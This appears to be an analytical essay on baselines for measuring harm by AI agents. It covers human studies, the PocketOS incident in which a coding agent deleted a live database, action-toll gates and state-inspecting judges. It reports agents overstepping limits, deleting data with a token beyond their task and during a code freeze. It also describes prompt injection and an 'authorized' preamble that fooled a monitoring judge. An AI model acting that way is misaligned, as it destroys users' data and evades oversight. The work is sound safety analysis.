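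Experiments on causation give his account some support. Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Joshua Knobe proposed in 2017 that people judge causes by imagining alternatives, and that norms affect which alternatives come to mind. People can more easily imagine a rule-breaker obeying the rule than someone else breaking it. If a server crashes only when two people log in at once, and one of the two who logged in had no permission, people will tend to say that person caused the crash, although both logins were needed.

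Their theory also predicts a less obvious result, which their experiments confirmed. If either login alone would have crashed the server, people see the rule-breaker as less of a cause than someone who had permission to log in. An AI that breaks a rule could therefore seem less responsible for damage when something permitted would have caused it at the same time.

In *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020) use normality to link the various effects of action and inaction. If they are right, people use inaction as a reference mainly because it is usually normal. The omission effect should then weaken or reverse for a driver, a nurse or a lifeguard, for whom acting is normal.

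### A cart on a hill

In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland asked participants directly about harm, but they asked how to classify it, not how much there was. In each story, a cart rolls down a hill and injures Tom. Depending on the story, John pushes the cart, puts down a rock that stops Tom from escaping, removes a rock that would have stopped the cart, or fails to put a rock in its way. Half the participants read that John knew Tom was there and could easily have spared him, and the other half read that John didn't know and couldn't be expected to.

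The researchers ran three experiments with 240 people in each, 30 for each version of each story. The first asked whether John did harm or allowed it, the second added "enabling harm" as an option, and the third asked how strongly people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that John should compensate Tom. The first figure in each cell is for the John who knew and the second is for the John who didn't.

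| What John does | "Doing harm", from two options | "Enabling harm", from three options | Should compensate Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | 83%, 57% | 13%, 53% | 6.2, 4.9 |
| Blocks Tom's escape | 60%, 40% | 53%, 77% | 6.0, 2.6 |
| Removes the rock | 63%, 20% | 37%, 63% | 5.9, 2.5 |
| Fails to stop the cart | 10%, 7% | 20%, 17% | 4.3, 2.6 |

Under an inaction baseline, John harmed Tom if he pushed the cart, blocked the escape or removed the rock, because Tom would have been unhurt if John had stayed at home. He didn't harm Tom if he only failed to stop the cart. When John knew about Tom, people's views on compensation followed that division quite closely. When he didn't know, people treated blocking the escape or removing the rock like failing to stop the cart, and only the John who pushed it scored above the midpoint of 4.

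An expected-conduct baseline explains more of the pattern. People would expect a John who knows about Tom to put a rock in front of the cart if he can do so easily, and participants leaned slightly towards making him pay when he didn't. They mostly thought a John who knew nothing shouldn't have to pay for moving a rock, since he had no reason to leave it alone. But this baseline doesn't explain why participants still favoured compensation for an innocent push, or why knowingly failing to help scored almost two points lower than knowingly pushing. People seem to consider what John should have done, whether he acted, and how directly his action led to the injury.

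### Harm, cause, wrongness and punishment

A designer fitting a baseline to human judgments must choose which ones to use, since the same participants can answer related questions differently. In the study by DeScioli and colleagues, students rated causing an injury by omission as about 41% less wrong than causing it by acting, but they gave the omission 84% less prison time, an average of 1.2 months compared with 7.3. The injury was the same in both stories, so neither percentage measures how badly the victim fared.

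Blame can also affect judgments that sound purely factual. Siegel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a man speeds home and has an accident that badly injures someone. Participants thought he had more control over the accident if he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying to hide their anniversary present. In the cart experiments, 63% said that John did harm when he knowingly removed the rock, but only 20% said so when he removed it unknowingly, even though his movements and Tom's injury were the same in both cases.

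This is a problem for anyone who hopes to measure harm first and assign blame afterwards. If knowing that John was at fault makes people more likely to say that he did harm, their answers already include some of the blame. A penalty trained on such answers might also treat agents according to their reputation. In the second study by Siegel and colleagues, people judged the same choices more harshly when they came from someone who had often hurt the stranger for a small profit. The first study showed a weaker trend in the same direction.

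None of these experiments varied the starting state, the result of inaction and the expected conduct separately while measuring how much harm participants thought someone had suffered. Participants were also never told that the actor was an AI. People may expect an AI to notice more than John did, or to intervene less than a human would, and either expectation could change the baseline they use.

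### Whether an AI should copy these judgments

Baron and Ritov consider omission bias a mistake because it prevents people from getting the outcomes they want. Suppose a flu will kill 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children and a vaccine will kill 6. An AI that accepted only as much vaccine risk as Ritov and Baron's reluctant participants did on average would reject the vaccine. In a country with a million children, 1,000 would then die instead of 600.

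One reply is that the parents weren't confused. They may think, as many doctors do, that killing a child is worse than failing to save one, and the inequality with $\lambda = 1$ expresses that view consistently. An AI that ignored that view would impose a different morality on the people it serves.

Another argument for copying the bias is that it guards against errors, since the system that recommends the vaccine may also have estimated its risks. If it acts only when the expected benefit is more than twice the expected harm, it can underestimate the vaccine's deaths by half and still not make things worse overall. This is a good reason for caution in an AI whose forecasts nobody can check. But the rule protects against errors in only one direction. An AI that underestimates deaths from the flu will wait when it should act, and the rule makes that error more harmful.

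The strongest evidence against copying people's judgments wholesale is how easily they change. McDonald (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on how moral judgments change when the same choice is described in positive or negative terms. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations in studies that compared different groups of people, and 0.22 after a correction for unpublished results. Lemli and Landy found that the form of the question matters too. Participants who chose between cancer treatments or rated them favoured the more effective but more painful one 60% of the time. The figure was 85% among participants who instead had to state how effective a treatment must be to make up for the pain. An AI that copied one group would disagree with the other, and nobody could say which group held the real human view.

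People also answer differently in different roles. *Scientific American* describes an online study in which 2,400 people imagined a flu with a 10% chance of killing and a vaccine with a 5% chance. Those who played a parent, a doctor or a medical director writing guidelines were more likely to choose the vaccine than those deciding for themselves. An AI that advises thousands of patients is much like the medical director, so an AI that copied people would copy the choices they make in that role, where they are less inclined to do nothing.

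Expectations raise a different concern because an AI can change them. Kahneman and colleagues observe that terms people first see as unfair may in time become the reference for judging new ones. Suppose an AI assistant passes a little more of its user's data to advertisers each month. If the baseline is what the user expects, each month's increase looks small, and after two years the user may expect no privacy. The harm measured from the starting-state baseline would still include the whole loss.

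## An AI agent that deletes a company's data

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. Nobody disputes that the agent did harm, so the case shows how much the measured amount of harm can vary with the baseline, even when every baseline shows some harm.

### Nine seconds on a Friday

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on the social network X by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS. Crane writes that on 24 April a coding agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the company's hosting provider,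 Railway.

To do this, it used an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deletes its backups. The newest copy Crane could recover was three months old.

Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side and confirms the main facts. The agent had called an older part of Railway's programming interface that deleted volumes immediately, while anyone deleting a volume on the website had 48 hours to undo it. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, but Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to pick.

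Railway also kept offsite copies in case of disaster, though the deletion made the backups look unavailable. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, both sides agree that Railway had restored the data by Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane was still waiting to hear whether the data could be recovered.

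Fortune (2025) reported an earlier case in which an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. This answer, which many people read as a confession, is weak evidence about the cause because the language model wrote it afterwards, in reply to an angry question. The command itself is much better evidence, and so is Abdelwahab's statement that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

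### One deletion, four baselines

Neither company has published how many bookings went missing, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the database held 10,000 bookings when the agent began work and 10 more arrived before the deletion. Without the deletion, it would have held 10,160 by Saturday noon and 10,310 by Sunday's recovery. The three-month-old backup held 7,000. For simplicity, suppose also that nobody recorded a new booking between the deletion and the recovery.

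| Baseline | Missing on Saturday, with the old backup | Missing on Sunday, after the full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 3,000 | None, and 10 more than at the start |
| Inaction | 3,160 | 300 |
| Stepwise inaction | 3,160 | 300 |
| Expected conduct | 3,160, plus an unfinished test task | 300, plus an unfinished test task |

On Saturday, all four baselines show nearly the same harm. On Sunday, the starting-state baseline shows none, because every booking that existed when the agent began is back. The other three still count as harm the loss of bookings that the firms would have taken in the meantime.

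The inaction and stepwise inaction baselines give the same result here only because the agent hadn't changed the live database before it ran the command that deleted the data. If it had corrected 50 wrong bookings that morning, the stepwise inaction baseline would include those corrections, because the agent would have skipped only the command, but the inaction baseline would not, because the agent would never have started.

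The baseline "had the agent never been used" also doesn't specify who would have done the work instead. An engineer might have fixed the credentials in a minute. But an engineer who found the same token and made the same guess would have lost the same data, because Railway's system would have carried out the request from a person too.

The counterfactual comparison applies equally to everyone else involved. The data would have survived if Railway had delayed the deletion, as it did for deletions made on its website, if Crane's token had covered only domains, or if Cursor had blocked the command. Any one of these changes would have prevented the whole loss, so the comparison assigns the whole loss to each party. This is the opposite of the case of the two thieves, where each escaped blame because of the other. A court would have to use some other method to divide the damages.

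### What a restored backup leaves out

Crane first restored the three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them. Crane expected that mismatch to take weeks to clean up.

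Sunday's recovery restored the records, but the firms had still gone without them on Saturday. It may also have created work, because the firms then had to transfer anything they had entered into the old copy over the weekend to the recovered one. International law would treat the return of the data as restitution and leave the lost day to compensation. The marsh likewise went through a period of loss between the oil spill and the regrowth.

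This matters for anyone who scores an agent by comparing the system before and after it acts. A company with excellent backups could run a careless agent for years and record no harm, because the score would credit the agent for the work of the people who restored the data before each comparison. Restoring data also doesn't undo some other kinds of damage. If the agent had copied the customers' records to a public website, PocketOS could have taken the page down, but anyone who had already saved the records would still have them.

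Railway's own remedy is to make every deletion through its programming interface take 48 hours to become final, and anyone with access can undo it during that time. This doesn't depend on a baseline, and it would have turned the PocketOS disaster into a short outage. But somebody still has to notice the deletion. An agent trained with the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts would have no reason to undo its own deletion, just as it had no reason to go back and close the door.

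### The rule the agent had

Applying the expected-conduct baseline requires knowing the agent's instructions. The agent quoted a rule against destructive or irreversible git commands "unless the user explicitly requests them". (Git is a program that tracks versions of code.) Crane says the rules the agent cited match Cursor's published language and his own project's rules.

The wording makes the user's request the baseline. If a user asks the agent to erase something, erasing it is expected conduct, however much is lost. If nobody asked, the comparison is with an agent that left it alone or stopped to ask. This seems right for a tool that works on other people's property, and it requires no forecasting.

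But deleting a volume at a hosting company isn't a git command, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover what the agent did. Any sensible engineer would have taken the rule to cover actions worse than the ones it lists, and the agent treated it that way too in its later message. So this baseline depends on an agent reading a rule broadly at the moment when a narrow reading would let it finish its task.

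A model can fail to follow even a perfectly worded rule. Crane reports that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a serious bug in the mode meant to restrict agents to planning, after an agent kept running commands when the user had told it to run nothing. He concludes that the systems the agent calls should enforce the rule, because they can refuse a request to delete data whatever the model has decided.

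### A default written into a contract

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes this kind of enforcement, with a baseline borrowed from insurance. Before an agent takes any action with outside consequences, a separate program charges the agent's budget a toll for the added risk. If the remaining budget can't cover the toll, the program blocks the action, replaces it with a safer one, or asks a human.

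The toll compares the action with a safe default, the least committing action that still serves the same intent. For sending an email, it is saving a draft. For paying an invoice, it is drafting the payment for approval, and for deleting a database table it is logging the proposed deletion without carrying it out. In symbols, the toll for action $a$ at time $t$ is

$$c_t(a) = \rho_t\big(L^{\text{do}(a)}\big) - \rho_t\big(L^{\text{do}(a^0)}\big)$$

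Here $a^0$ is the safe default, and $L$ is the total loss by the end if the agent takes that action now and then follows a fixed policy. The function $\rho_t$ turns the possible losses into one number and gives extra weight to the worst ones. Chen's standard choice is $\rho(L) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma L}]$, where a larger $\gamma$ means more caution.

Suppose a deletion has a 1% chance of hitting live data, which would cost $1 million, and otherwise costs nothing. The average loss is $10,000. Logging the proposal carries no risk, so with losses measured in thousands of dollars and $\gamma$ at 0.005, the toll for deleting is about $181,000. An agent with a budget of $100,000 couldn't delete the volume, and the program would log the proposal instead.

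This is a stepwise comparison against a useful alternative instead of against doing nothing. Its main novelty is that the contract fixes this default in advance, so an operator can't look at the toll and then pick a more convenient comparison. The factories that inflated their waste gas show what can happen when the party that pays also influences the baseline.

A default fixed early can still be a bad one. If the contract paired "delete the volume" with "delete the volume in an hour", and the delayed deletion carried a risk of $150,000, the toll would fall from $181,000 to $31,000. Chen's definition rules this out by requiring the default to be the least committing action, but somebody still has to check that each default meets the definition. The default's consequences can also change after the contract is signed. If an agent has already made a system fragile, even the safe option will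 look risky, and the agent's next risky action will look less harmful by comparison.

The gate makes a cautious upper estimate of each action's toll, runs the action only if the estimate fits the remaining budget, and then subtracts the estimate from that budget. Chen proves that if, with probability $1-\delta$, every estimate is at least as high as the true toll, then with at least that probability the true tolls of all the agent's actions add up to no more than the starting budget.

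The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on its condition. By its own account, the PocketOS agent believed the volume belonged only to the test system. If the program estimating the toll had used the same assumption, it would have produced a low toll and allowed the deletion. A fixed default specifies what to compare the deletion with, but the program still needs correct information about what is on the disk.

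### Splitting a deletion into pieces

An agent might try to reduce its total charge by deleting a database one table at a time. Chen prevents this by basing the charge on the total exposure within a boundary, such as one company over one week. Suppose the total charge is the square of the number of tables deleted. Deleting ten tables at once then adds a charge of 100. Deleting them one at a time adds 1, then 3, then 5 and so on up to 19, which also totals 100.

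If the count restarts with every new session, the total for ten sessions is only 10. Chen acknowledges that the result doesn't cover several sessions, related companies or a second agent working for the first, unless the boundary in the contract is wide enough to include them. Much the same loophole let a robot avoid its side-effect penalty by building another robot.

In this scheme, an irreversible action carries a positive toll if the extra loss is possible in at least one plausible model of the world, nothing the agent does later can make up for it, and the risk measure registers it. During Railway's 48-hour delay, the second condition does not hold because the agent can still make up for the loss. A sensible contract would therefore set a lower toll for the same command now than it would have in April.

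Chen doesn't claim that tolls make outcomes better overall. An agent whose options are all risky may refuse to work, and a high toll on one action may steer an agent toward another that does more damage elsewhere.

### Where the gate has been tried

A companion paper, Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, turns the proposal into software. It sorts every action into one of seven classes, each with its own default:

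| Class of action | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Count the rows in a table | The action itself |
| Adding data | Insert a row | The action itself |
| Small payment | Give store credit | The action itself |
| Reversible change | Update a row | Work out the change and record it, without applying it |
| Destruction | Delete a table | Log the proposed operation |
| Large payment | Issue a refund | Draft it for human approval |
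| Commitment to outsiders | Send an email to a customer | Pass it to a human |

Deleting PocketOS's volume would count as destruction or, because the command went to another company's system, as a commitment to outsiders. The default for either category would have saved the data. The earlier steps are less well covered. Reading has a toll of zero, though it draws on a separate reading budget, so an agent could open the file containing the token while using very little of that budget.

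The scheme also assumes that the agent never holds credentials of its own, so it can propose actions but only the gate can authorize them. At PocketOS, the agent found a working token on the disk and could have used it to bypass any gate. Chen says that the scheme doesn't protect against stolen credentials, so preventing the deletion would also have depended on whoever stored the token.

Chen ran the software on a database, a customer-service setting with refunds, and recorded agent sessions from two public tests in retail and air travel. In each, the gate blocked most actions when the budget was low and allowed more as it grew. The budget needed to release half of the agents' authority ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, a factor of 22, so a company can't simply copy another business's figure.

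In a live test, three models proposed actions on a real database through the same contract. At a low budget, none of them caused any loss, but this result is weaker than it sounds because a gate that refuses nearly everything will prevent nearly every loss. The models differed in how many more actions they proposed after the gate refused one, which an insurer would want to know. Chen left some checks for later, including how much the results depend on the cutoff between small and large payments.

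### Releasing an answer or withholding it

An AI that only answers questions can't delete anything, but people act on its answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no stake in what happens as a result. A guardrail uses the same estimates to predict whether releasing an answer would cause a specified harm, and compares that with withholding it. The system stays silent if

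$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of harm if it releases the answer, $p_0$ is the probability if it withholds it, and $\alpha$ is a threshold.

The baseline is again stepwise, with silence as the default. Because the rule compares odds, it is stricter when the world is otherwise safe. If an answer raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the left side is about 2.3. If it raises the probability from 50% to 60%, the left side is about 0.4. With $\alpha$ at 1, the system would withhold the first answer and release the second, although the second adds about eleven times as much risk. A designer could correct this by also limiting the added probability.

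When harm is measured against silence, silence always scores zero, however dangerous it is. Suppose an engineer halfway through moving a live database asks which of two copies is current. If the system says nothing, the engineer has to guess, but this doesn't count as harm. Bengio and colleagues allow a refusal to trigger a safe fallback, presumably something like calling in a human. The protection then depends on the fallback, and somebody has to design one for each setting where stopping is risky, such as driving a car on a winding road.

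The paper is a formal argument and reports no experiment. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare to begin with and if training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Their proof doesn't cover mistakes caused only by too little data. If the PocketOS agent's explanation is right, it made that kind of mistake, because it lacked information about what the volume held. A disinterested predictor missing the same information could have predicted that the deletion was harmless.

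### A judge that inspects the system

Tolls and guardrails depend on a forecast. A judge working afterwards can examine what happened, but it has to check the right evidence. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared the record of what an agent did and said with the state in which it left the system.

They gave a language model a definition of harm and varied only what it could see. One judge read the agent's record. Another never saw the record but could inspect the system with tools that can't change anything. A third had both. The tests covered an agent working with files, an agent using a browser, and OS-Harm, a set of 150 computer tasks that people had already labelled as safe or unsafe. These are the shares of real harms that the judges caught:

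| What the judge could see | Files (44 harms) | Browser (22) | OS-Harm (61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's record | 68% | 23% | 67% |
| The state of the system | 89% | 95% | 64% |
| Both, in a single judge | 91% | 91% | 69% |
| Two separate judges, counting an alarm from either | 93% | 95% | 77% |

In one browser test, the agent replaced a user's payment card with a false one. The record showed only that the agent had saved a card, but the right card was gone from the system.

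Two separate judges did better than one judge with all the evidence, although in the file and browser tests the margin was only an episode or two. A clearer finding is that a judge investigated less when it also had the record of what had happened. On the OS-Harm tasks, it made 12.6 tool calls on average with the record and 24.1 without it. The extra coverage from two separate judges also brought more false alarms: 15 in 86 harmless OS-Harm episodes, compared with 6 for the judge that read only the record.

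A judge that inspects the system also needs a record of what used to be there. In one file test, the agent deleted some documents. The state-only judge missed the deletion because a deleted file looks the same as a file that never existed. The judge that also had the record of the agent's actions caught it because the record contained the delete command. Someone inspecting PocketOS's account on Friday evening would have had the same difficulty without an inventory from Friday morning. The starting state is the easiest baseline to record if this is done before the agent begins.

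The answer key contained the opposite mistake. It listed one episode as a harm because a file that directs network traffic contained malicious entries. The judges that inspected the system reported that the entries were there before the agent started, and the answer key's own evidence supported this. Defining harm as a list of bad conditions has the same weakness, because a condition on the list may have existed before the agent acted.

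### Telling the judge that everything was authorized

Setia and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a task could mislead a judge. The agent copied private files with the same command every time, but in some runs its instructions began by describing it as a fully authorized agent in a secure laboratory. The judge that read the record caught 4 of 6 thefts without that introduction and 1 of 6 with it. Six runs of each kind are too few to rule out chance. The judge that saw only the system caught all 6 thefts with and without the introduction, because it never saw the wording.

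If the effect is real, it is a problem for any expected-conduct baseline based on the agent's instructions, because whoever writes the instructions can make a theft look like expected conduct. A company would do better to take the standard from a source that neither the agent nor the person directing it can edit. Chen's contract is based on the same reasoning.

In these tests, the researchers used one agent model in each environment and didn't repeat the judgments to check that they were stable. They don't recommend the judge as a live monitor, because it is expensive and its results vary. They suggest running it once over a set of tests to discover how agents do damage, then writing cheap, fixed checks for those kinds of damage.

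### Harm in a world left as it was

Across all the tests, the judge that read the record caught ten harms that the state-only judge missed. In eight, the agent had complied with a harmful instruction but left the system in its original state. Three involved prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page and the agent follows them. OS-Harm counts clear progress towards an unsafe goal as unsafe, even if the agent never reaches it.

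For these eight, the state of the system is no different from what it would be under the starting-state, inaction or stepwise baselines. Only a comparison with how the agent should have behaved shows anything wrong. For compensation, it seems right to say there was no harm, since nobody ended up worse off. But such cases still matter when deciding whether to keep using an agent. If Railway's system had rejected the token, PocketOS would have lost nothing that Friday, but Crane would still have had an agent that was ready to delete a volume on a guess.
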